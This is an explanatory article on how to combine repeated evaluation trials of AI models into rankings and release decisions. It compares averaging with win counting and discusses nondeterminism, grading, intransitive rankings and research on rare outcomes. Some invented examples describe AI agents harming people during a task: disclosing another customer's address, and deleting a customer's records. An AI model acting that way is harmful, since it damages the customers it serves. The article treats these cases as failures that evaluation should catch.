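# How to aggregate repeated evaluation trials of an AI model into ranking and release decisions

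## What repeated trials record and what has to be decided

To evaluate an AI model, someone gives it an input and grades what it produces. Companies and public bodies use the results to compare models and to judge whether a particular model is fit for use. A model rarely does exactly the same thing twice, so careful evaluators run each test several times. Someone then has to combine the results into a single decision, and different reasonable ways of combining them can lead to opposite decisions from the same data.

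Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, and a trial as one attempt at a task. Trials are also called "runs" or "episodes". A grader, which may be a program, a person or a second AI model, gives each trial a number called its reward. In a pass-or-fail test, the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. An aggregation rule is any procedure that turns the results of many trials into one score, one ranking of models or one verdict. Examples include taking the arithmetic mean and "reject the model if any trial did serious damage".

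Many current tests evaluate agents. An agent is a model plus the software that lets it call tools, such as a search engine or a command line, read the results and continue over many steps. Trials of agents can be long. For example, version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, allows eight hours per trial.

### Why the same model gives different results

Some of the variation between trials is by design. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every candidate token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws less probable tokens. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, which should make the output repeatable.

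Some variation remains, which Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces to rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order of additions. The server's load therefore slightly changes the computed probabilities. When two tokens have nearly equal probabilities, this can change which one ranks first.

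One different token can decide a trial. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 software problems and looked for the point where the runs diverged. In one pair of runs, both at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B had to change a component of Django, a web framework. The two runs matched for 93 tokens. Then the first planned to search for the component and the second planned to check the source code. The plans sound alike, but the first run looked only in one assumed file, put its patch in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, found the right spot and passed. Every token the model writes and every tool output it gets back becomes part of the input for the next step, so an early difference tends to grow.

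The agent's environment also varies. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes a statistics task on which some models begin by installing a large set of software libraries. This works under a generous memory limit, but under a tight one the system kills the trial during installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. A model that writes the mathematics from scratch gets through under the tight limit. Anthropic's engineers also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because response times vary with traffic, though they had not measured this formally. Over months, the outside software that tasks depend on changes. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, counts this drift among the defects that agent benchmarks accumulate after release.

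Tests of customer-service agents add a simulated user, a second language model instructed to play the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) describes this setup in τ-bench, a widely used test of this kind. The simulated customer has a goal, such as returning a delivered order, and the agent has to draw out the details in conversation and then act on a database under the shop's policies. The customer's lines are sampled, like the agent's, so two trials of the same task will usually contain different conversations. Simulated customers also behave differently from people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found this by replacing the simulator with people while keeping the agent and the grading the same.

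A language model used as a grader adds variation of its own. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) separated this from variation in the trials themselves by repeating whole trials three times, each with a fresh environment, simulated user and agent, and then having the grading model mark one fixed set of transcripts three times. Such checks can go wrong unnoticed. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) found that the service relaying the grading requests had stored earlier answers. At first, 99.8% of the repeat gradings were exact copies, which would have made the graders look perfectly consistent.

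To limit this variation, *ContractBench* (2026) uses a virtual clock, fixed random seeds and temperature 0, and most of its tasks then give the same result every time. A handful still vary, mainly under tight time or rate limits, which *ContractBench* attributes to the agent's own strategy. Something must still cause the strategy to differ at temperature 0, and the rounding effect seems the most likely cause.

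Repeating the trial reduces the error from only some of these sources. Sampling luck differs from trial to trial and tends to average out. A memory limit applies to every trial, so a hundred trials under it can agree closely and still give a wrong estimate of what the model would do with more memory.

### What a trial leaves behind

The simplest trial result is pass or fail. In τ-bench, a trial passes if the database ends in the one correct state and the agent's messages contain the information the customer asked for. A graded reward keeps more detail, such as a judging model's score from 0 to 5 or the fraction of checks the work satisfied.

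When a task has several graders, the evaluator has to decide how to combine their results. Anthropic's guide gives the example of a refund, with checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than $100 and sent a confirmation. Under binary scoring, every grader must pass the trial. Weighted scoring only requires the combined score to reach a threshold, so an agent that skips the identity check may still pass with points from the other checks.

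Skipping that check is worse than losing a point, which is why it helps to keep a separate record of the harm each trial did or could have done, whatever its reward. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists the failures that τ-bench reveals, including wrong information, policy violations and incomplete transactions. These failures harm the customer to quite different degrees, but all receive a reward of 0. The reward also misses some harm entirely. An agent that reads out a stranger's address while correctly processing a return still passes, because the database ends in the right state.

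Rewards can also be too low. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. Because a reward is a judgement on a trial, evaluators can revise it without repeating the trial. Terminal-Bench's version numbers distinguish changes to the tasks or the agent's environment, which require new trials, from changes to the grader, which only require regrading the old ones.

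The table below shows the usual layout, with invented numbers. Two models attempt three customer-service tasks four times each, and a grader awards 0 to 10 points. Four trials is a realistic number. *VitaBench* (2025), a benchmark with simulated users, chose four runs after a resampling analysis of 32 trials. The dagger marks a trial in which the agent completed the refund but disclosed another customer's address.

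| Task | Model | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | A | 8 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 8.25 |
| Refund | B | 7 | 8† | 7 | 7 | 7.25 |
| Flight change | A | 7 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 5.75 |
| Flight change | B | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7.00 |
| Order cancellation | A | 9 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 6.75 |
| Order cancellation | B | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8.00 |

Both models attempt the same tasks. The trial numbers are only labels, so nothing connects Model A's third attempt at the flight change with Model B's third attempt.

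### Ranking models and releasing one

Ranking means putting models in order, for a leaderboard or a purchase, while a release decision is about whether one model meets a standard. Benchmark results inform both. In its draft guidance, NIST, the US standards institute, connects good benchmarking practice with procurement and implementation decisions, but acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective of an evaluation.

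For a ranking, an order is enough, and an order is easier to get right than a level. The reason is a cancellation. Write Model A's average reward in a test as

$$\bar X_A = \mu + a_A + t + g + e_A$$

Here μ is the average level of all models in the conditions that matter, and a_A is Model A's distance above or below it. The term t is the amount by which these particular tasks are easier than the ones the model will meet in use, and g is the amount by which these graders are more lenient than the standard intends. Whatever is peculiar to Model A in this test goes into e_A: a task that happens to suit it, a grader with a taste for its style, the luck of sampling. If Model B faces the same tasks and the same graders, the difference between the two is

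$$\bar X_A - \bar X_B = (a_A - a_B) + (e_A - e_B)$$

and t and g have dropped out. They don't drop out when an evaluator holds Model A's average against a fixed bar. If the tasks were half a point too easy, the model looks half a point better than it is.

Generalizability theory, a branch of educational measurement, distinguishes the errors that matter in these two situations. *A taxonomy of reliability indices for cluster‐level constructs* explains that relative error matters when comparing two schools, and absolute error matters when comparing one school's score with a threshold. Absolute error contains every component of relative error, plus the overall easiness of the items and the overall leniency of the raters. Its variance is therefore never smaller than that of relative error. *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking* makes this point about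 human raters of creativity tests, and it applies unchanged to AI models.

Tests of AI agents show the same pattern. Buchanan and colleagues found and repaired defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Across 19 agents, scores then rose by as much as 12 percentage points, but the order barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 means an identical order). The old scores therefore ranked the agents almost the same way, but anyone who had required, say, 60% for release could have rejected an agent that deserved to pass. The pattern also appears among graders in *K-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on scientists' requests. The judging models broadly agreed on which runs were more scientifically accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.76, but their scores differed by 1.47 points on average, the widest gap on any of the test's criteria.

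An evaluator who only needs a ranking can compare answers in pairs instead of scoring them. When Anand had judging models choose the better of two answers, they disagreed far less about the systems than when they scored each answer from 0 to 5. The study covered only eleven systems, and the pairwise method introduced a bias, since a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. If the test includes both orders, pairwise comparison looks like the better method for ranking. It is of little use for release decisions, because a model can beat its rival nine times in ten even when both are bad.

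A release decision requires an estimate of harm as well as the model's absolute level of performance. Harm depends on how often a failure happens, how bad it is and how often people will use the model. If a model discloses a customer's data in one conversation out of 10,000 and handles five million conversations a month, it will make 500 disclosures a month. It would rank above a rival that discloses data twice as often, but that ranking doesn't help decide whether 500 disclosures a month are acceptable.

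A model with high scores can still fail often. In *K-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol led on every score-based measure but left 37.1% of its runs empty. Empty runs may be a nuisance for a scientist who can simply ask again, but they could be disqualifying in an unattended process. People tend to read the top of a leaderboard as the safest choice, a habit that *From Forecasting Leaderboards to Deployment Decisions* (2026) criticises in forecasting. It proposes treating a winner as advice for deployment only after evaluators have measured the model's usefulness in the deployed setting and applied tests that they fixed beforehand.

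The two main aggregation rules are win counting and averaging. Win counting compares two models round by round and ranks the one that wins more rounds first, regardless of the size of each win. Averaging ranks the model with the higher mean reward first. Because the mean includes the full margin of every round, one very bad trial can cancel many narrow wins.

In the invented table, Model A wins ten of the twelve rounds when trials are paired by number. Model B has the higher mean, 7.42 against 6.92, but it also disclosed a customer's address, which neither the win count nor the mean reflects. A buyer who wants the model that usually gives the better answer has a reason to choose A. A company that is accountable for every conversation might prefer B's steadier rewards, or refuse to release either model. Evaluators have to decide which rule suits which decision, and how the answer changes when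 one rare failure can outweigh many successes.

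## Theory: when counting wins and averaging rewards disagree

In the invented table of customer-service trials, Model A won ten of twelve rounds but had the lower mean reward. Basic probability theory is enough to show which kinds of test rule out this disagreement and which easily produce it.

### The two rules in symbols

Let X be the reward that Model A earns in one trial at a task, and Y the reward that Model B earns in one trial at the same task. Both vary from trial to trial. E[X] stands for the expected reward, the mean that Model A would approach over a very long run of trials, and P(X > Y) for the probability that A's reward is higher than B's. Averaging puts Model A first when

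$$E[X] > E[Y]$$

and win counting puts it first when

$$P(X > Y) > P(Y > X)$$

To handle ties, Montes, Montes and De Baets (2018), in *Multivariate winning probabilities*, split each one between the two sides. They define the winning probability as

$$Q(X,Y) = P(X > Y) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(X = Y)$$

and call X "statistically preferred" to Y when Q(X,Y) is at least one half. Since Q exceeds one half exactly when A wins more often than it loses, this is win counting under another name.

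Machine-learning researchers call P(X > Y) the probability of improvement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommended reporting its average over tasks in reinforcement learning, where algorithms learn by trial and error and researchers had mostly compared means and medians. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) recommends it for agent scaffolds, the programs that organise a model's calls into a workflow. In one comparison in that paper, an elaborate automated search called ShinkaEvolve and a simple baseline each designed a scaffold for competition mathematics. Ten evaluations of each scaffold gave an estimated probability of 0.49, almost even, that ShinkaEvolve's would beat the baseline's in a single run.

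An evaluator has to estimate this probability from a few trials, and pairing the models' trials by number is a poor method because the result depends on the order of the trials. In the invented table, Model A earned 7, 8, 0 and 8 on the flight change and Model B earned 6, 7, 8 and 7, so A wins three rounds to one. If B's trials were listed in the order 8, 7, 6, 7, each model would win two rounds.

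The remedy is to compare every trial of one model with every trial of the other. With n trials of Model A and m of Model B, the estimate is

$$\hat Q = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} s(x_i, y_j)$$

where s is 1 if A's reward is higher, ½ if the two are equal and 0 if B's is higher. The Mann–Whitney test, a standard method for comparing two groups, uses the same count. On the flight change, A collects 9 points from the 16 pairs, or 0.56. It collects 0.91 on the refund and 0.56 on the order cancellation, which averages to 0.68. Pairing by number gave ten wins in twelve, or 0.83, so a good part of A's lead came from the order in which someone happened to list the trials.

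All-pairs counting assumes that the trials are independent. If the evaluator ran both models' third trials with the same simulated customer or in the same busy hour, pairing those two trials keeps information that the all-pairs count discards.

### Pass-or-fail trials, and a trap in counting tasks

When rewards can only be 0 or 1, the two rules cannot disagree. If A passes and B fails, X − Y is 1. If B passes and A fails, it is −1. If both pass or both fail, it is 0. Writing **1**[·] for a quantity that is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise,

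$$X - Y = \mathbf{1}[X > Y] - \mathbf{1}[Y > X]$$

Taking expected values of both sides gives

$$E[X] - E[Y] = P(X > Y) - P(Y > X)$$

Averaging compares the models by the gap on the left side, win counting compares them by the gap on the right, and the two gaps are equal. If A passes 70% of its trials and B passes 60%, independently, A wins 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% of rounds and loses 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%. The difference is ten percentage points, the same as the difference in pass rates. The first equation holds in every round, so the result doesn't require independent trials or depend on how the evaluator pairs them.

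The argument works for any two reward values, because every win then has the same margin, but it fails with three or more. Suppose a grader gives 1 for a pass, 0 for a harmless failure and −20 for a harmful one. The margin of a win can then be 1, 20 or 21 points, so the number of wins no longer determines the difference in means.

Even with strict pass-or-fail grading, the disagreement can come back if the evaluator counts tasks instead of trials. Take two models with these success rates on three tasks:

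| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |

Model A wins two of three tasks, yet B's mean is far higher. The identity still holds at the trial level. A's win rate exceeds its loss rate by 0.1 on each of the first two tasks and falls short by 1 on the third, and these differences average −0.27, which equals the gap between the means. The two methods disagree because counting task wins gives a ten-point lead the same weight as a hundred-point lead. A reader therefore can't infer "our model wins most trials" from "our model wins on most tasks", or the reverse.

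### One large loss against many small wins

With graded rewards, the gap between the rules can grow without limit. Suppose Model A earns 10 in 99% of trials and loses 2,000 in the remaining 1%, while Model B earns 8 every time. A wins 99% of rounds. The means are

$$E[X] = 0.99 \times 10 + 0.01 \times (-2000) = 9.9 - 20 = -10.1, \qquad E[Y] = 8$$

Win counting ranks A first by about as wide a margin as model comparisons ever produce, but averaging ranks B first by 18.1 points per trial.

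To see where the rules part company, suppose A beats B by a margin g in an ordinary round and trails it by L in a bad one, and that a fraction p of rounds are bad. Win counting puts A first whenever p is below one half, whatever L is. Averaging puts B first when

$$pL > (1-p)\,g, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad \frac{L}{g} > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

At a failure rate of 1%, the right-hand side is 99, so B has the higher mean if A's deficit in a bad round is more than 99 times its usual margin. In the example, g is 2 and L is 2,008, a ratio of 1,004. If the loss stayed at 2,000, A would have to fail less than about once in 1,005 trials to regain the higher mean. If the failure rate stayed at 1%, the loss would have to be smaller than 190. Neither change would move A's win rate by more than one percentage point.

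A rare gain can also make the two measures disagree, by raising the mean of a system that loses most rounds. Gideoni and colleagues imagine a steady scaffold that always scores 20% and a noisy one that scores 12% nine times in ten and 100% once in ten. The steady one wins 90% of rounds, but the noisy one has a slightly higher mean, at 20.8%. They use the example to warn against means, but whether the warning applies depends on the use. Someone who can run the scaffold many times and recognise a perfect result would want the noisy one.

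Both rules depend on the difference D = X − Y. Averaging tests whether the mean of D is positive, and win counting tests, ties aside, whether the median is positive. *The behavioral meaning of the median* makes this connection explicit. In the worked example, D is 2 in 99% of rounds and −2,008 in 1%, so its median is 2 and its mean is −18.1. The mean and median of D are close when its distribution is roughly symmetric and further apart when it has a long tail on one side.

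The result also depends on the size of a round. If each round compares the total reward from a batch of 100 trials, 63% of A's batches contain at least one failure, and a single failure loses the batch. B then wins most rounds, so counting wins and averaging rewards agree. The forum post *Median utility rather than mean?* makes a similar point about people who choose the option with the best median outcome. Over many choices taken together, they act much like people who maximise the mean, except in situations too rare or too extreme to average out.

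### When the rules have to agree

Symmetry is one safe case. If X and Y are independent and each has a symmetric distribution, D is symmetric as well, so its mean and median coincide. For normal distributions, the familiar bell curves, *Beyond Lamport, Towards Probabilistic Fair Ordering* (2025) gives a short proof based on the formula

$$P(X > Y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_X - \mu_Y}{\sqrt{\sigma_X^2 + \sigma_Y^2}}\right)$$

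Here μ and σ are each model's mean and standard deviation, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Because Φ is increasing and Φ(0) = 1/2, A wins more than half of the rounds exactly when its mean is higher. If A's mean is 8, the other model's mean is 7.5, and both standard deviations are 1, A wins about 64% of rounds.

Rewards from agents are often nothing like a bell curve. Many trials succeed fully and some collapse to zero, as in the invented table. A condition called first-order stochastic dominance covers distributions of any shape. Model A dominates Model B if, for every threshold t, A is at least as likely as B to earn more than t:

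$$P(X > t) \ge P(Y > t) \quad \text{for all } t$$

When both models have the same number of trials, an evaluator can check for dominance in the observed rewards by sorting each list and comparing them position by position. On the refund task, A's sorted rewards are 8, 8, 8, 9 and B's are 7, 7, 7, 8, so A dominates. On the flight change task, A's are 0, 7, 8, 8 and B's are 6, 7, 7, 8. A is lower in the first position and higher in the third, so neither model dominates.

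*Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) shows that if Model A dominates Model B, A's mean reward is at least as high as B's. If the trials are independent, A also wins at least as often as it loses. If B were compared with an identical copy of itself, Q would be one half by symmetry. Replacing the copy with A cannot lower Q, because whatever reward B earns, A is at least as likely as the copy to reach it and at least as likely to exceed it.

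Independence matters in that argument. Suppose the reward depends on how busy the servers are, and quiet, normal and busy hours are equally common. Model A earns 1, 2 and 4 in those hours, and Model B earns 2, 3 and 1. Sorted, A's rewards are 1, 2, 4 and B's are 1, 2, 3, so A dominates and has the higher mean. But when both models run in the same hour, B wins two hours out of three. *Sklar's Theorem in an Imprecise Setting* (2016) notes that dominance does not in general imply statistical preference and lists extra conditions under which it does.

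A model can win most rounds without dominating, even when trials are independent. In the example with the loss of 2,000, A wins 99% of rounds but doesn't dominate, because B is more likely to earn more than 0. *Invariant measures of disagreement with stochastic dominance* (2018) calls a majority of wins too loose a condition to stand in for dominance. When one model dominates the other, that settles the ranking for anyone who agrees on which rewards are better than which. But in many pairs neither model will dominate, and the evaluator then has to pick a rule for ranking them.

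### Rankings that run in a circle

Averaging rewards gives each model a single score, so it always produces a ranking. Counting head-to-head wins may not, because A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A.

Suppose three models each earn one of three equally likely rewards, independently: Model A earns 2, 4 or 9, Model B earns 1, 6 or 8, and Model C earns 3, 5 or 7. Any two models have nine equally likely pairs of rewards. A beats B in five of the nine, because its 9 beats all three of B's rewards and its 2 and 4 each beat B's 1. B beats C in five, because its 8 beats all three of C's rewards and its 6 beats C's 3 and 5. C beats A in five, because its 7 and 5 each beat A's 2 and 4, and its 3 beats A's 2. Counting wins therefore puts A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A, while averaging rewards ties all three models at 5.

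Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybuła described the phenomenon in 1959 and, according to *Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018), applied it to testing the strength of steel bars. With three independent options, each can beat the next in the circle with probability as high as 0.618. With four, the probability can reach two thirds. *Intransitive Dice* (2013) describes a set of four dice by the statistician Bradley Efron that reaches this value. In that set, a die with faces 0, 0, 4, 4, 4, 4 beats one with a 3 on every face, which in turn beats one with faces 2, 2, 2, 2, 6, 6, each time with probability two thirds. The means of these three dice are 2.67, 3 and 3.33, so in both pairings the die with the lower mean wins more often.

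Counting the tasks each model wins can produce a circle, even in pass-or-fail tests. *Max-Min Probabilities in the Voting Paradox* (Usiskin, 1964) starts from the classic voting example, in which a third of the voters rank three candidates A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. The same thing happens on a benchmark if three models finish in these orders on three tasks, with each model beating the next on two of the three.

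It is hard to say from theory how often circles would occur among real models. Polymath (2022), in *The probability that a random triple of dice is transitive*, studied the question for random dice, comparing them by the all-pairs count. Across the mathematical literature, the answer depends on how the dice are drawn. Almost no triples of many-sided dice form a circle under some schemes, while under others the share approaches a quarter, the same as for three coin flips. Sampling error can also produce a circle where none exists. If an evaluator settles each of the three comparisons with one fresh trial per model, a circle can appear by chance with probability up to 8/27, a bound that Butler and Pogrebna cite from earlier work.

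One way to force an order is to run all the models at once and rank them by how often each comes out on top. Montes and colleagues analyse this method. It always yields an order, with possible ties, but they give an example in which the top-ranked option loses to each of its rivals in a straight pair. Cherry, in *Apple Pie Paradox*, sets out a neater case from a talk that the statistician Colin Blyth gave in 1972. A diner rates pies from 1 to 6, and the ratings vary from visit to visit:

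| Pie | Ratings and their probabilities | Mean | Probability of being the best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 3 always | 3.00 | 0.29 |
| Blueberry | 1 (0.51) or 5 (0.49) | 2.96 | 0.38 |
| Cherry | 2 (0.56), 4 (0.22) or 6 (0.22) | 3.32 | 0.33 |

In pairwise comparisons, apple beats the other two with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.56, and cherry beats blueberry with probability 0.62, so the pairwise order is apple, cherry, blueberry. The order by mean is cherry, apple, blueberry. The order by chance of being the best of the three is blueberry, cherry, apple, which is the reverse of the pairwise order.

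This matters for the "probability of dominance" that Gideoni and colleagues propose for choosing among many scaffolds. It is the probability that one scaffold beats all the others at once, which is the last column of the table, and is unrelated to stochastic dominance despite its name. This method can favour an erratic option over a steady one, and its ranking depends on which options are included. If the restaurant runs out of cherry pie, blueberry drops from first place to last. Similarly, a leaderboard using this method could reorder two models because a third had been withdrawn.

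### Averages depend on the reward scale

Win counting uses only the order of the rewards. An evaluator can square the rewards, take their logarithms or replace them with grades from "terrible" to "excellent" without changing any wins, as long as better results still score higher. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant or adding a constant to them doesn't change the ranking by mean reward either, but stretching one part of the scale more than another can reverse it.

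If a grader scores Model A, which either earns 10 or loses 2,000, on a scale from 0 to 10, it has to record the disaster as 0. The three possible results keep their order, since 0 is still worse than 8 and 8 is still worse than 10. But Model A's mean is now 9.9, ahead of Model B's 8. Model A ranks first on any scale where the disaster scores above −190, and Model B ranks first if it scores lower. Whoever wrote the grading instructions has in effect decided the ranking, perhaps without thinking about disasters.

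Averaging across tasks requires a second choice of scale. Agarwal and colleagues describe the usual practice for Atari games of rescaling each game's scores so that random play scores 0 and an average human scores 1. This doesn't change the order of models within a game, but it determines how much each game's points count in the average. Suppose A leads by 2 points on one game and B leads by 3 on another. On raw scores, B has the higher mean. If the gap between random and human play is 10 points on the first game and 30 on the second, A's lead becomes 0.2 and B's becomes 0.1, so A has the higher mean.

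Sometimes no sensible common scale exists. Gideoni and colleagues compared search methods on nine mathematical problems. In one, the score was a number of spheres, 438 for one method and 402 for another. In a second, it was an area near 0.036. A plain average of the two would depend almost entirely on the number of spheres. They counted problems instead and found that one simple baseline matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine.

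How much an evaluator can conclude thus depends on how much information the reward scale carries. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022) sets out a range of comparison rules on this basis. If only the order of the scores is meaningful, the evaluator can use only first-order dominance. If differences between scores are fully meaningful, the evaluator can compare models by expected utility. If only some differences are comparable, the evaluator can rank more pairs of models than first-order dominance allows, but some pairs remain unranked. A judging model's score from 0 to 5 probably belongs in this middle group. Few people would insist that the step from 1 to 2 is worth exactly as much as the step from 4 to 5, but most would agree that going from 0 to 5 is worth more than either.

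### The case for each rule

The argument for averaging comes from expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern formalised in the 1940s. A utility is a number for how much an outcome matters to the person deciding. They proved that anyone whose choices satisfy certain consistency conditions acts as though they were maximising expected utility. If rewards are utilities, averaging is the right rule, and no number of small wins can make up for a lower mean.

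The theory also lets a company check its reward values against the risks it would accept. Setting the disaster at −2,000 implies that the company would be indifferent between a certain 8 and a gamble that pays 10 but ends in the disaster about once in 1,005 tries. That figure overstates the harm if its managers would take the gamble at one in a hundred, and far understates it if they would refuse at one in a million. Managers may find it hard to say what odds they would accept, but averaging rewards already assumes an answer.

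A more practical argument is that models are used many times, so total reward matters more than the number of wins. Over 10,000 uses, Model A's total reward will be about −101,000 and Model B's will be 80,000, even though A will do better in about 9,900 of them. This argument assumes that harms add up across uses, which may not be true of a failure bad enough to end the service.

Win counting is best justified in contests. Butler and Pogrebna retell a scenario from Butler and Blavatskyy's *The voting paradox … with a single voter?* (2019), in which a fund manager rewards the broker whose portfolio earns the most over a year. Portfolio A returns $4 million with probability two thirds and $1 million otherwise, B returns $3 million for certain, and C returns $5 million with probability one third and $2 million otherwise. All three have a mean of $3 million. A broker facing one rival should choose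 A if the rival holds B, B if the rival holds C, and C if the rival holds A.

Butler and Pogrebna name the statistician John Pratt among the critics who regard the circle as proof that such preferences are unreasonable. They themselves side with Blyth in defending the preferences, partly because businesses offer such incentives. The defence seems right for contests, and it is consistent with expected utility. The broker's utility is 1 for beating the rival and 0 for losing, so expected utility is the probability of winning. The best choice changes with the rival because the prize is for beating that particular rival. But most buyers of AI models aren't in a contest. They will install one model, and the value of its results doesn't depend on how often it would have beaten a model they didn't buy.

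A better reason for a buyer to count wins is doubt about the rewards. If the scores are only ordinal, a mean relies on distances between them that the grader never measured, while a win count uses only their order. Win counts are also less sensitive to wrong scores. Errors in 1% of one model's trials can shift its winning probability by at most one percentage point, whereas a single extreme error can shift its mean by any amount. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the runs and averages the rest. This keeps some information about margins, but for the model that loses 2,000 in 1% of trials, it would discard those losses and report a score of 10.

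Whether to rank models by mean reward or by wins can depend on what caused a single extreme reward. Suppose Model A earns 8 in 99 trials and −2,000 in the hundredth, while Model B earns 7 every time. A wins 99% of rounds, but its mean is −12.08. If the −2,000 is a meaningless number written by a grading program that crashed, A is the better model and its mean is useless. If A received it for deleting a customer's records, the decision should rest on the mean. The rewards are identical in both cases, so no aggregation rule can distinguish them, and someone has to read the transcript of that trial.

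## Experiments: how much weight rare outcomes get in choices from experience

Many people choose between AI models by trying each one a few times and forming an impression. The impression combines several results into one verdict, so this is an informal way of aggregating trials. Psychologists have studied choices of this kind for more than twenty years, mostly with small gambles. Their main finding is that people who learn about an option by trying it tend to choose as if its rare outcomes were even rarer than they are.

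### Two buttons and one choice that counts

The usual experiment is the sampling paradigm. A participant sees two buttons and knows nothing about their payoffs. Each click shows one payoff drawn at random from that button's distribution, but these clicks pay nothing. Participants can click in any order and as often as they like, then choose one button for a draw that pays real money. A comparison group reads a description of the same two options and chooses without sampling. The difference between the two groups' choices is the description-experience gap.

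Hertwig, Barron and colleagues ran this experiment with 100 students at the Technion in Haifa (*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, 2004). Half read descriptions of the options and half sampled their outcomes. Each student faced three of six problems, so 25 readers and 25 samplers answered each one. A point was worth two cents. In the table, every option pays 0 when it doesn't pay the amount shown.

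| Option with the higher mean | Other option | Readers choosing the higher mean | Samplers choosing the higher mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (probability 0.8) | 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 4 (0.2) | 3 (0.25) | 64% | 44% |
| −3 for certain | −32 (0.1) | 64% | 28% |
| −3 for certain | −4 (0.8) | 28% | 56% |
| 32 (0.1) | 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 32 (0.025) | 3 (0.25) | 64% | 12% |

When the choice was between a 10% chance of winning 32 and a certain 3, 48% of readers but only 20% of samplers took the gamble. In the problem most like an AI model with an occasional bad failure, 36% of readers and 72% of samplers accepted a 10% chance of losing 32. Across the six problems, the groups differed by 36 percentage points on average.

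The readers behaved roughly as prospect theory predicts. This theory, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, holds that people who are told the odds act as if small probabilities were larger than they are. The samplers underweighted small probabilities, acting as if they were smaller than they are. Researchers infer these weights from people's choices, so someone who underweights an outcome may still have a fair idea of its odds.

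The samplers' choices also fit win counting. If each round compares one independent draw from each option, the option that most samplers chose wins more rounds than it loses in five of the six problems. In the other, 4 at 0.2 against 3 at 0.25, the two options win equally often. Averaging favours the left-hand option in every row, but most samplers rejected it in four of them. This doesn't prove that anyone counted wins, because a person who averaged a handful of draws would often choose the same way, since so few draws often include no rare outcome. The order in which people sample the buttons and compare the results may also contribute to these choices.

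### How much small samples explain

The students stopped early, after a median of 15 draws per problem, or about seven per button. In the problem with the 10% chance of 32, 18 of the 25 samplers never saw the 32. With seven draws, the chance of missing it is 0.9⁷, or 48%, so about 12 students would be expected to miss it. The group was probably unlucky too, which may have exaggerated the difference in that problem.

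Even people who see a rare outcome tend to see it too seldom. If 1,000 people each drew 20 times from an option with a 10% outcome, they would see that outcome twice on average. Hertwig and colleagues calculated that 285 of them would see it exactly twice, 323 more often, and 392 once or never. In their experiment, 78% of samplers saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied, and their choices followed what they had seen. When the risky button carried a possible loss of 32, all 12 students who saw the loss less often than expected chose that button, compared with 6 of the other 13.

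Later draws also predicted choices better than earlier ones. Hertwig and colleagues split each student's draws from each button into an earlier and a later half. The average payoffs in the later half predicted 75% of final choices, and those in the earlier half predicted 59%. If people rely more on their latest draws, a rare outcome has even less influence, because it is unlikely to be among them.

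Later experiments found smaller gaps. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) reanalysed more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. The gap averaged 9.7 percentage points when measured by choices consistent with neglecting the rare outcome, and 13.4 when measured against prospect theory's predictions. The gap was about 20 points when one option was safe and about 7.5 when both were risky. Two risky options can each have rare outcomes, whose effects may partly cancel. Two AI models are usually both risky options, so the lower figure may be the better guide for choosing between them. Replacing a dependable manual process with a model looks more like a choice between a safe option and a risky one.

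Wulff and colleagues conclude that small samples are the largest cause of the gap. People drew a median of 20 times across both options, and in 36% of cases at least one possible outcome never appeared. Small samples also made the choice look easier than it was. The median difference between the two observed averages was about 40% of the larger one, about twice the difference between the true means in the described problems. People used their draws fairly sensibly. They typically chose the option with the higher observed average 66% of the time when every outcome had appeared, and 89% of the time when at least one was missing. People who read descriptions of the options chose the one with the higher mean only 55% of the time.

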